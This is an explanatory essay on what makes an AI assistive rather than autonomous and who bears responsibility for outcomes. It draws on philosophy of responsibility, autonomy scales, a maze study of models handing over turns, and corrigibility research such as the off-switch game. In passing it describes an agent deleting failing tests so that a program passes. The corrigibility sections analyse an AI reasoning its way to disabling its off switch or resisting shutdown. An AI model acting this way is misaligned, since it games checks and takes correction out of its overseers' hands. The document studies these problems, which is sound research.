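# Human-controlled AI assistants: what makes an AI assistive, and who is responsible for what it and its user do together

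## The driver, the warning system and the question of responsibility

An assistive AI informs a person, advises her or carries out steps for her while she keeps the authority to decide what happens. Examples include software that flags a suspicious scan for a doctor and a coding program that waits for approval before it changes a file. An autonomous AI chooses and carries out actions without a person directing or approving each one. An assistive AI's controller is the person who can direct, approve, change or stop what it does. When controller and AI together produce a good or bad result, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers all ask who is responsible, but they often mean different things by the question.

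Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, studied how people assign blame and credit by giving participants a story about a driver. She comes to a junction in bad visibility while another car, which has priority, approaches from the right. Her own car has an AI assistant that can only alert her, with a spoken message or by making the steering wheel vibrate. She alone steers and brakes. The assistant is on in some versions of the story and off in others, and the story ends either with a crash or without one.

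### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the wheel vibrates, the driver doesn't brake, and the cars collide. Causal responsibility concerns what brought about the collision. The causes include her failure to brake, the fog and, if the alert came a second late, that delay. Listing these causes does not yet blame anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but whether she deserves blame is a separate question.

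Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame, of credit or of a demand for justification, and one of these can apply without the others. For Maximilian Kiener, writing on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, a responsible person is one who owes others an explanation of her conduct, and a good enough explanation can make blame inappropriate. The driver might explain that the wheel only began to vibrate when she was already in the junction. That could clear her of blame, but she would still owe the people in the other car the explanation. People can also earn blame for minor wrongs, but minimally decent behaviour hardly seems to earn praise, so a driver who stops when her car warns her gets little credit, although people would readily blame her for driving on.

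People also have responsibilities that come with their roles, before anything has gone wrong. An older edition of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions a lawyer's responsibility to her client, which is to behave according to certain standards. The driver is responsible for watching the road and giving way. The manufacturer is plausibly responsible for testing the detector and telling buyers what it misses. People are often blamed afterwards for neglecting such responsibilities, though a driver can meet all of hers and still hit someone.

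Finally, legal liability is a duty under the law to pay for an outcome, or exposure to punishment for it. Kiener separates the question of who pays from the question of who deserves blame. If a driver ignores the alert and misses the other car by luck, she has caused no damage to pay for, but her passengers may still blame her.

### What the driver controls and what she knows

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). A person must have had enough control over what she did, and she must have been suitably aware of what she was doing. Each condition is necessary, and together they are sufficient. Some philosophers treat awareness as part of control, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains. Neil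 Levy links the two because, he argues, nobody can deliberately guide her behaviour by considerations she is unaware of.

The driver seems to meet the control condition easily, because a warning leaves her every choice she had before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a device that leaves a driver hardly any choice, a breath-test lock used in several countries that stops a car from starting until the driver passes the test. But control comes in degrees, and a driver can control the pedals without controlling the outcome. If the alert comes half a second before impact, she can brake as hard as possible and still crash.

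Philosophers have long disputed whether the driver must also have been able to do otherwise to be responsible. In a 1969 thought experiment, Harry Frankfurt imagined a man, Black, who wants Jones to perform some action and stands ready to make him do it. Black never has to step in, because Jones does it on his own. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. As a rough equivalent, suppose a driver brakes in a car whose automatic emergency brake would have stopped it if she had not. The car would have stopped anyway, but the stop still seems to be her doing. Critics reply that Black can be certain what Jones will do only if prior causes already fix it, and that anyone who thinks such causes rule out responsibility will then deny that Jones is responsible.

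The warning bears mainly on the knowledge condition, because it gives the driver a reason to use the control she already has over the car but doesn't add to that control. According to the literature, she may have to be aware of what she is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and the alternatives. With the assistant off, she knows she is entering a junction but may not know she is cutting across a car with priority, which is what makes the act wrong. If the wheel vibrates and she understands the signal, she knows that something is there, that someone could get hurt and that she can brake. By this reasoning, a working assistant makes her *more* responsible for a crash, because it takes away an excuse. Longin and colleagues mention this as one possibility before reporting their participants' views.

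To hold the driver responsible, some philosophers require that she foresaw the particular kind of harm that occurred, while others require only that she foresaw some harm to someone. A vibration alone supports the general belief much better than the specific one. Philosophers also disagree about whether she must have had the belief consciously in mind at that moment. Those who think she need not have give the example of a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. Forgetting does not seem to excuse the babysitter.

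Ignorance also does not excuse a person who is to blame for being ignorant. If the driver turned the assistant off because the voice annoyed her, or never bothered to find out what the vibration meant, most philosophers would trace her blame for the crash back to that earlier choice. Holly Smith calls such a choice a "benighting act". Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Levy argue that the driver is to blame for the earlier choice only if she knew at the time that it was wrong, or if her ignorance at that point resulted from a still earlier choice that she knew was wrong. Few people skip a precaution while consciously thinking that they ought to take it, so much everyday blame would be unjustified. Philosophers developed many of the rival theories largely to avoid that conclusion.

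False alarms make responsibility harder to assign. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. One of its operators testified that she had become used to its cryptic error messages, most of which did not involve patient safety. She tended to ignore them, and so she failed to notice that the machine was about to deliver an overdose. A driver whose steering wheel vibrates at every parked van could likewise miss a warning of real danger. Whether that is her fault depends on what she could reasonably have understood from the signal, and the people who set the detector's sensitivity influenced that.

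### Whether the system itself can be responsible

Most philosophers deny that present computer systems can be morally responsible for anything, according to the February 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing, so on their view the assistant is not responsible even if the driver has an excuse. Some argue that computers lack mental states, or that punishing them is pointless because they cannot suffer. Carissa Véliz calls them "moral zombies", because they may act like moral agents without feeling anything. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that a system whose capacities come from engineers and programmers lacks the autonomy that moral agency requires. Bernd Stahl argues that computers do not understand the information they process, since understanding a moral statement requires the ability to take part in moral discussion. His argument looks the most vulnerable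 to technical progress, because chatbots now at least appear to take part in such discussion, while Véliz's does not depend on how well a machine talks.

Some philosophers disagree. Daniel Dennett suggested in 1997 that one could hold a computer responsible if it had beliefs about its own beliefs and could reason about its own desires, as the fictional HAL 9000 does. John Sullins would count a robot as a full moral agent if it could do a human nurse's job on its own and understood the duties involved. A device that vibrates a steering wheel falls far short of both standards. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. People correct or punish a dog that damages property without thinking it morally responsible, and they could likewise modify or delete a program that behaves badly. Deborah Johnson objects that treating computers as moral agents draws attention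 away from the people who design and use them. Her objection has force in the driver's case, because deleting the software might prevent another crash but would not make anyone answer for this one.

### The responsibility gap

It may turn out, then, that no person meets the conditions for blame and that the machine is not the kind of thing that can be blamed. A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone ought to be responsible although no one meets the conditions. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines make such gaps increasingly common.

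Matthias starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes how it will behave, so whoever operates it as the manual directs takes over control and, with it, responsibility. If the machine doesn't behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible. A man who burns his house down with a candle is to blame for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the maker is. Responsibility also shrinks as control does. Matthias imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss.

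Suppose the vehicle can now learn. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. It falls into a hole again, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it had gathered after landing. Matthias generalises from the way people build such systems. Programmers can inspect and correct every line they write, whereas someone who trains a neural network, a program that stores what it learns as numerical weights, can test how it behaves but cannot read what it has stored. A machine that keeps learning by trial and error while in use has to make some mistakes to improve. At each stage the designer gives up more control to the machine and its surroundings, until nobody has enough control to bear responsibility fairly.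 Matthias also thinks that society cannot do without such machines, so he wants moral practice and legislation to deal with this gap in responsibility.

Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible in the sandstorm case, which raises the question of why the learning vehicle is any worse. His answer rests largely on how common cases like the vehicle's will become. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gives a stronger answer, at least for war. He argues that someone must be able to take responsibility for each death, because otherwise one side treats the other like vermin. A weapon that *typically* leaves nobody responsible violates that standard, whereas the occasional accident is a regrettable failure to meet it.

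Sparrow imagines an AI-directed aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, and he asks who would be responsible. The programmers are not to blame if they disclosed the risk, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less they could have predicted or controlled what it did. He compares them to parents whose children have left home. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an officer does when ordering long-range artillery fire. But once a weapon, unlike a shell, really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders no longer determine what it does. The remaining candidate is the machine, which cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, whereas Matthias expects people to go on using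 learning machines.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could fill the gap by accepting responsibility for what the robots do, as if signing a blank check. That would settle who has to answer, but it is less clear that blaming that person would be fair, which was Sparrow's worry about the officer. The philosopher Sven Nyholm disputes the assumption that such machines act alone, since he sees them as acting under human supervision.

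### Keeping a person in control

Both versions of the argument apply only to harms that no human sufficiently controlled. If the machine's output can cause harm only through a human decision, someone meets the control condition. The driver meets it because the car brakes only if she brakes, even though her assistant may have learned from a million junctions in ways that its makers cannot reconstruct. Sparrow grants that, for weapons, a rule requiring human operators to approve any use of lethal force would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term. He doubts that the rule would last, because the pace of combat will favour weapons that do not have to wait for human approval.

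Sparrow has another doubt, which applies even while the rule holds. Researchers were working on cockpit displays in which an AI interprets the radar data and marks each object as friend or foe. If the display wrongly marks a target as hostile and the pilot fires on it, he made the decision himself, but on information he had little chance to check. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible. A driver who enters the junction because her assistant stayed silent is in much the same position, since she had full control of the car but a false belief about the road.

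Matthias goes further and lists car navigation computers among the machines that people cannot supervise, because the machine has information that the operator lacks. He also dismisses the idea of having a human expert check a machine's cancer diagnoses, since the machine is meant for places without an expert and would be unnecessary where there was one. This argument is too hasty for cars, where the driver is present anyway and the alert adds to what she can see for herself. But he has found the weak point of the remedy. The assistant is most useful when fog hides the other car, which is also when the driver is least able to tell whether the alert is right.

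The driver's case raises two questions. The first is what makes the AI in her car an assistant, given that it affects what she believes about the road and therefore what she does. The second is how her authority affects who is responsible, and whether being the only one who can brake is enough to make her responsible for the crash.

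## What separates an assistant from an autonomous system

The alert in the driver's car changes what she does, but so would a road sign or a shout from the back seat. Influence alone doesn't make a system autonomous. Autonomy depends on who decides, and product labels do little to show that. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reviewed research on AI agents, roughly programs that take actions as well as answer questions, and found no widely accepted definition. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition stresses that a language model directs its own processes and tool use. People routinely call a coding program an agent even when it waits for permission before every edit, which makes it not very independent. The paper also cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when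 they needed to take over. Participants also hesitated to give an agent instructions because they couldn't tell how far it would go.

### Five questions about control

A person can control one part of what a system does and not another, so it helps to ask five separate questions. Who sets the goal? Who chooses the means? Who carries out the action? Who can stop or reverse it? And who can alter the system itself? For four kinds of system, the usual answers look like this:

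| | Warning chime | System that recommends a decision | Coding agent that needs approval for each step | Agent that runs unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the goal | Driver | User | User | User at the start, then the agent fills in sub-goals |
| Chooses the means | Driver | User, from what the system proposes | User, by accepting or refusing what the agent proposes | Agent |
| Carries out the action | Driver | User | Agent | Agent |
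| Can stop or reverse it | Driver | User | User, before each step | User, if she is watching and the action is reversible |
| Can alter the system | Maker; driver can switch it off | Maker, or the organisation that runs it | Developer; user sets permissions | Developer and deployer; also the agent, if it can edit its own settings |

Whether a person approves each step matters more than who carries it out. The coding agent edits the files itself, while a doctor who consults recommendation software writes the prescription herself, but both systems are assistants because nothing happens until a person agrees to it. The unattended agent also edits files itself, but it is autonomous because it takes steps that nobody approves one by one.

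The questions about goal and means together measure latitude, which is how much of the two the AI chooses instead of the controller. The controller can choose the goal while the AI chooses the means. Suppose a user tells an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests that fail. She set the goal, but the agent met it by means she would have refused. If she had been approving each step, she could have refused the deletion, but if the agent ran overnight, she would not find out until morning.

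Being able to stop an agent also doesn't mean being able to undo what it has done. An off switch can't recall an email that the agent has already sent, and it is useless if nobody is watching. Some arrangements fall between step-by-step approval and an unattended run. In what Nyholm calls supervised agency, for example, an agent pursues goals within rules while an authority watches and can take over.

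The person using a system often doesn't have the power to alter it. The driver can ignore the chime or switch it off, but its maker decided what counts as a hazard. A user who approves every step of a coding agent controls each action, while the developer influences which actions come up for approval. A system that learns while in use, like Matthias's Mars vehicle, in a sense alters itself.

### What the published scales measure

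Engineers have long graded automation, usually on a single scale. Sheridan and Verplank drew up the best-known one in 1978 for remotely operated undersea machines. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reprints its ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. At level 7 it acts and then tells the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

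The coding agent in the table is at level 5, so its work stops if the user doesn't respond. At level 6, the work would continue without a response.

The driver's chime has no obvious place on this ladder. It does more than level 1, but level 2 requires a complete set of options, and a chime offers none. Gao and colleagues mention collision warning systems as an example of levels 5 and 6, which seems wrong because a system that only warns has no action to carry out.

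*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a way round this problem. It splits a task into four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. The driver's assistant detects the other car and works out that it is a danger, so it automates much of the first two functions and none of the last two. The recommendation software also automates some of the deciding, but none of the acting. The coding agent automates nearly all of the acting, while a person makes the final decisions.

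Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do as well as taking over part of it. A driver who trusts her chime may look to the right less often, even though the chime leaves every decision to her. Their model describes well for designers where the machine does the work, but it doesn't separately record who set the goal or who can alter the system.

The standard scale for cars comes from SAE, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). The important break is between levels 2 and 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, explains that up to level 2, "you are driving", even with your feet off the pedals and your hands not steering. From level 3, "you are not driving" while the feature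 is on, even if you are sitting in the driver's seat.

A level 2 car can keep to its lane and adjust its speed at the same time, but the driver must constantly supervise it. A level 3 car might make exactly the same movements in the same traffic jam, but the person in the driver's seat no longer has to supervise it. She must still drive when the driving feature prompts her to. At levels 4 and 5, the feature never requires her to take over. The difference between levels 2 and 3 is therefore who has the job of driving, which an observer couldn't tell from the car's movements.

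SAE assigns that job by the system's design, not by what people actually do. In its example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels during a single trip.

SAE's taxonomy excludes systems that only warn, as well as automatic emergency braking, which intervenes only for a moment. Neither changes the driver's role. PAVE lists both as examples of level 0. Under either classification, the woman at the foggy junction is driving, but that doesn't settle who is liable for the crash. An older SAE summary, *Automated driving*, describes the levels as "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal".

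Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade software agents by the role left to the user. They take one agent and one request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and show how the work would go at each of five levels:

- **Operator.** The user plans the work and does much of it. The agent suggests search queries, summarises what she reads and completes her code when she wants it to.
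- **Collaborator.** Both of them plan and work. The user can edit the agent's plan, keep the data analysis for herself and take over the agent's part at any time.
- **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks for her expertise and preferences. She can pause it and request changes, but she can't take the work over.
- **Approver.** The agent comes to her only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants her to sign off on a consequential action.
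- **Observer.** The agent does everything. She can read its activity logs, and her only control is an emergency off switch.

Feng and colleagues use "approver" for a user whom the agent consults only in exceptional cases. The term could suggest someone who must approve each step a coding agent takes, but they count an agent that must consult its user before every action as having *low* autonomy.

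Even so, the step-by-step coding agent doesn't fit neatly into one level of the scale. Feng and colleagues combine who plans and who approves into a single user role. If the agent draws up the whole plan and then asks permission for each edit, its user is a consultant during planning but an operator during approval. Others have still adopted the scale. For example, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organisation's own agents by risk, uses all five levels and requires stricter governance at the higher ones.

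### Capability and latitude

None of the answers in the table depends on how good the system is. The coding agent that needs approval and the one that runs unattended could be the same model on the same computer, with one setting changed. Feng and colleagues centre their argument on this point, using an example in which the model, tools and computer stay fixed across all five levels and only the user's role changes. They conclude that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that it doesn't simply grow with skill.

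A simple system can also run without supervision. Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which does large numbers of sums in the background with nobody watching. Automatic emergency braking is a more familiar example of a system that performs a single task without anyone's approval.

Gao and colleagues, by contrast, rank AI agents by technique and ability, with rule-based programs near the bottom and systems with memory, learning and something like a personality at the top. They write that AI systems can operate autonomously once they can reason and make decisions. That may be true, but a system that is able to work alone may not have permission to. Their ranking therefore doesn't measure human control. It would put a highly capable model that needs consent to save a file above a simple script that deletes files every night.

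Capability and latitude tend to rise together in practice. Approving every step of a fast, reliable agent is tedious, so its owner has a reason to stop. Approval may also be less useful when the agent understands the task better than the person does. Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy, and that a user may make the result worse if the material is too complex for her to follow. These are reasons why people might give a capable system more latitude, but they don't show that it already has it.

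An agent's skill and its latitude are also hard to separate in tests of autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose that evaluators first run an agent on a set of tasks with no human help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as fully autonomous. If not, the user gives approvals and refusals, then advice, then more help until the agent succeeds, and the amount of help determines its level. But an incompetent agent designed never to ask for help would fail the unaided round for lack of skill. It would then receive help and end up with a lower autonomy level than its design gives it. The test measures how much help an agent needs better than it measures how much control its user has. Questions of responsibility require isolating latitude, and psychologists have varied it in experiments to see whether blame changes with it.

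### Advice that people almost always follow

Suppose a hospital has software that recommends for or against a biopsy, and a doctor follows its recommendation in 980 of 1,000 cases. Formally, she chooses the means and carries out the action, so the software is an assistant. But anyone who knew its recommendations could predict almost all of her decisions.

By SAE's reasoning, the doctor is the decision-maker because the design gives her that role, even if she neglects it. Feng and colleagues, however, judge that an agent that can earn money entirely on its own poses similar risks to one that can do so after a simple approval from its user. If approval takes only a click, requiring it may not make anyone much safer.

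Both points can be right, because one is about who has authority and the other is about what is likely to happen. But neither point, nor the 98 per cent figure, shows whether the doctor is really choosing. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. One doctor reads every scan, spots those 20 and rejects them. Another barely looks and rejects 20 at random, which on average catches fewer than one of the errors. Both follow the software equally often, but only the first doctor's judgement does much to determine what happens to the patients.

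How often a doctor agrees with the software's advice is less informative than what she would do if the advice were wrong. If she would notice and decide otherwise, a high rate of agreement means only that she and the software are both good at the job. If she wouldn't, the software is choosing the means and she is carrying them out, which gives it a lot of latitude that nobody granted it. It still counts as assistive as long as she could refuse its advice, even if she rarely does. But if she lacks the time, knowledge or options to refuse, her control is only formal.

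The order of events can help tell these cases apart. Gao and colleagues distinguish a set-up in which the person sees the AI's prediction before deciding from one in which she makes her own prediction before seeing the AI's. The second set-up can leave a record of what she thought beforehand. If her first view matched the AI's in 900 cases, and she ended up following it in those and 80 more, the advice changed her mind 80 times, not 980. She and the AI could still have made the same mistakes in the other 900, but she didn't get hers from the AI.

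Feng and colleagues worry that users who lose interest will approve actions carelessly, and that an agent with goals of its own could gradually lead such users to approve risky actions. They leave open how to prevent this.

### Who divides the work

Control can also move back and forth during a task. Gao and colleagues describe four ways this happens. In a takeover, the AI passes control to the person, for example because it can't handle a situation. In a handover, the person passes control to the AI. The other two are overrides, in which either the person or the AI seizes control from the other. The power to decide when control moves can matter more than any single action.

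Gao and colleagues argue for human-led control, in which an AI may adjust operational goals along the way, but people define the fundamental goals and make the critical decisions. They apply this principle even to the most advanced agents in their ranking. They reject designs that give people and AI equal roles because they think these undermine human agency and can reduce engagement.

This is a design proposal, not a finding that human-led teams perform best. Gao and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which combinations of people and AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone. They also report that some researchers want authority over the division of tasks to be shared more equally. They allow for an AI override in rare cases where the person performs very badly, which is hard to reconcile with giving people the final decision. Emergency braking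 is probably the best case for this exception, because a driver about to hit a wall has no time to discuss what to do.

An adaptive system changes its own level of automation during a task, while an adaptable system leaves the change to the person. According to a review by Calhoun that Gao and colleagues cite, people tend to prefer adaptable systems, which also had advantages for performance and for how heavy the work felt. However, adaptable systems give the person one more decision to make, and she may make it badly if she is distracted.

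*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite arrangement, in which a language model decides who acts. A model and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the pair succeeded as soon as either figure reached the target. Only one figure could move per turn. The model could move its own figure or give the turn to the person, with or without a recommended direction, which the person could ignore. The model received the whole maze, while the person saw only the area around their own figure.

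Li and colleagues varied who was better placed. The shortest route to the target was five moves for one figure and seven for the other, or five for both. They also had each model solve 50 mazes alone, because a model might involve a person for a good reason or simply because it is lost. Four of the paper's authors were the human players, in 480 games altogether. The figures for the model's first decision in each game, with 40 games behind each percentage, were:

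| Model | Mazes solved alone | Involved the person when the model's route was shorter | When the routes were equal | When the person's route was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three models that could solve the maze alone usually involved the person when she was better placed and almost never otherwise. Command R, a model from 2024, involved people without much regard to whether they could help. Averaged over the three conditions, it involved the person in about 42 per cent of first decisions, against about 28 per cent for GPT 5.6 Sol, so a higher average doesn't show that a model is a more cooperative partner. The study had four models and four players, who also wrote the paper, so Li and colleagues treat these comparisons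 as descriptive and don't claim that greater ability causes better division of work.

No model opened a game by giving the person a turn without telling her which way to go, and such handovers were rare or absent throughout. A recommendation usually made sense because the model could see the whole maze and the person could not, so this result doesn't necessarily show reluctance to let people decide. The instructions also called the partner a teammate and never mentioned that it was human, so the experiment is a poor test of whether models respect human authority.

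The players had little authority. The experimenters had set the goal, and the model decided on every turn who would move. A player could choose her own direction only on turns that the model assigned to her, and she couldn't take a turn that the model assigned to itself. She was closer to being the model's assistant than its controller. Li and colleagues measured how well a model divides work when the decision is left to it, and they warn against using the results to justify less human oversight where the consequences are real.

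## How an assistant can be designed to defer to the human

The models in Li and colleagues' maze decided who would move, and nothing in the game gave them a reason to leave that decision to a person. A designer can impose human control from outside, with an approval step or an off switch. But an AI with a fixed objective may do better by bypassing the switch, since it can't finish its task once switched off. Some researchers have therefore looked for designs in which the AI best achieves its objective by letting the person decide.

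### A game in which one player knows the goal

The best-known design of this kind is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning watches how someone behaves and works out what she is after. Used naively, it could produce a robot that sees a person make coffee every morning and starts to want coffee itself. The assistance game avoids this by giving the AI one permanent objective, which is to get the human what *she* wants. The model has these parts:

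- a set of possible states of the world;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the AI;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- a parameter, θ (theta), that describes what the human wants;
- a reward function that turns the state, the two actions and θ into a number;
- a starting distribution, known to both players, over states and values of θ;
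- a discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less.

At each step, both players see the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The only difference between them is that the human knows θ from the start and the AI never observes it, so the AI has to estimate it from her actions. Learning and teaching both raise the shared reward, so the AI doesn't need separate instructions to learn, and the human doesn't need them to teach.

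To teach a robot what she wants, a person may have to do a task slightly worse than she would alone. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and then the robot makes a much larger batch. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and working alone she would make two, worth 1.02. A robot that starts with no idea of θ and assumes she is acting as if alone would infer only that she prefers staples, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is about 4 more than the 90 staples.

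Without such teaching, an AI may never learn a person's goal by watching her. A driver who slows down near a junction, for example, may be giving way or looking for a parking space. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on how confident the AI can become when an action is optimal under two goals. If the action is the only good one under the first goal and one of two equally good ones under the second, an AI that starts out considering the goals equally likely can't become more than two-thirds confident in the first, however rational the person is.

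These games are also hard to solve. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the human is rational. In their solutions to larger problems, the simulated human still taught the robot, and the robot obtained more reward for her by interpreting her actions as teaching.

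### The off-switch game

The same team, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, used the idea to study shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The AI moves first and has three choices. It can act on its plan at once, which may mean disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, for a score of 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the AI off. If the plan goes ahead, the AI's score is the plan's value to the human, but the AI has only a probability distribution over that value.

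Suppose the AI's plan is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the AI waits for her decision, and she knows what the plan is worth, she allows it when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, which is better than acting at once (−2) or dropping the plan (0).

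Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the AI gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. Waiting helps because her choice depends on the plan's value. If she decided by flipping a coin, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the AI would do better to switch itself off.

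People do misjudge plans, of course. Let the human make the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Now take a more promising plan, worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 7. Waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20, or 9 − 11e, so it pays only if e is below 2/11, about 0.18. The threshold moves a great deal with the AI's confidence:

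| Probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Let the human decide | Deferring is best if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |

An AI that is 60 per cent sure of its plan should defer even to someone who makes the wrong decision 40 per cent of the time, but an AI that is 99 per cent sure will go ahead without consulting someone who is wrong only 2 per cent of the time.

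This kind of deference depends on the AI's uncertainty about what the human wants and the human's competence at choosing it. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. The paper assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which favors deference more than a constant error rate would. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and found that the AI's choice always depends on only five statistics.

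A designer can't simply make the AI as uncertain as possible about what its user wants, because the AI then can't tell which plan to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse when the AI has more actions to choose from.

A person's competence also depends on what they can see. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues, who studied off-switch games in which the players have different information. They showed that private information can lead even an AI with the right goals to resist shutdown. In the fog example, if the car could brake and its detector had picked up a vehicle that the driver couldn't see, asking her first would leave the decision to the party with less information.

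In the off-switch game, the human's authority is conditional because the AI waits for her decision only while it estimates that waiting is better. She may have no way to inspect those estimates. A coding agent that needs approval for each edit instead waits because of a setting, regardless of how good its user's judgement is.

### What happens when the model is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the AI correctly knows what the human *might* want, even if it doesn't know which possibility is true. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops that assumption. Its AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If θ is 1, the risky action loses 50. But in one case out of ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the AI values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

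The faulty version values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its choice. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever she does. An off switch that the AI may ignore doesn't help either, because nothing the faulty AI learns from the command would make it stop.

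A built-in rule to shut down on command helps. The human can then get a value of 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But the losses return if the AI can reach its goal by a route on which the switch doesn't work. Carey also tried rewarding the AI for shutting down. A large reward makes the working system shut down as well as the faulty one. A reward that exactly replaces what the AI expected to get by continuing works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the AI's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases that reward.

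Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left wrongly specified models to future work, and Carey accepts that their theorems hold when the prior and the reward function contain no errors. But people need an off switch most when everything else has failed, so it is a weak defense to say that a bad enough bug will ruin any design. Carey proposes a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately and that would work even if the rest of the system were badly wrong. The AI would also need a small incentive to keep the module.

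### What happens when the AI has learned enough

The table suggests that even an AI with a correct model defers less as it learns what the human wants. In the lower rows, where the AI has learned more, it tolerates fewer mistakes from her. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, which sets out the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this problem starts well before the AI has finished learning.

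An AI might give equal probability to three possible goals. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers about to switch it off and concludes that the first goal was wrong, but it can't tell which of the other two is right. Letting the humans take over may then be better than compromising between the two, since the humans will pursue the right one. But the AI could also avoid shutdown, find out which goal is right and pursue it more effectively than the humans would. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noticed a version of this problem. In their model, the AI learns only from the human's decision, and they warn that an AI with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

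*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, so it asks, learns that it is red, and makes red paperclips.

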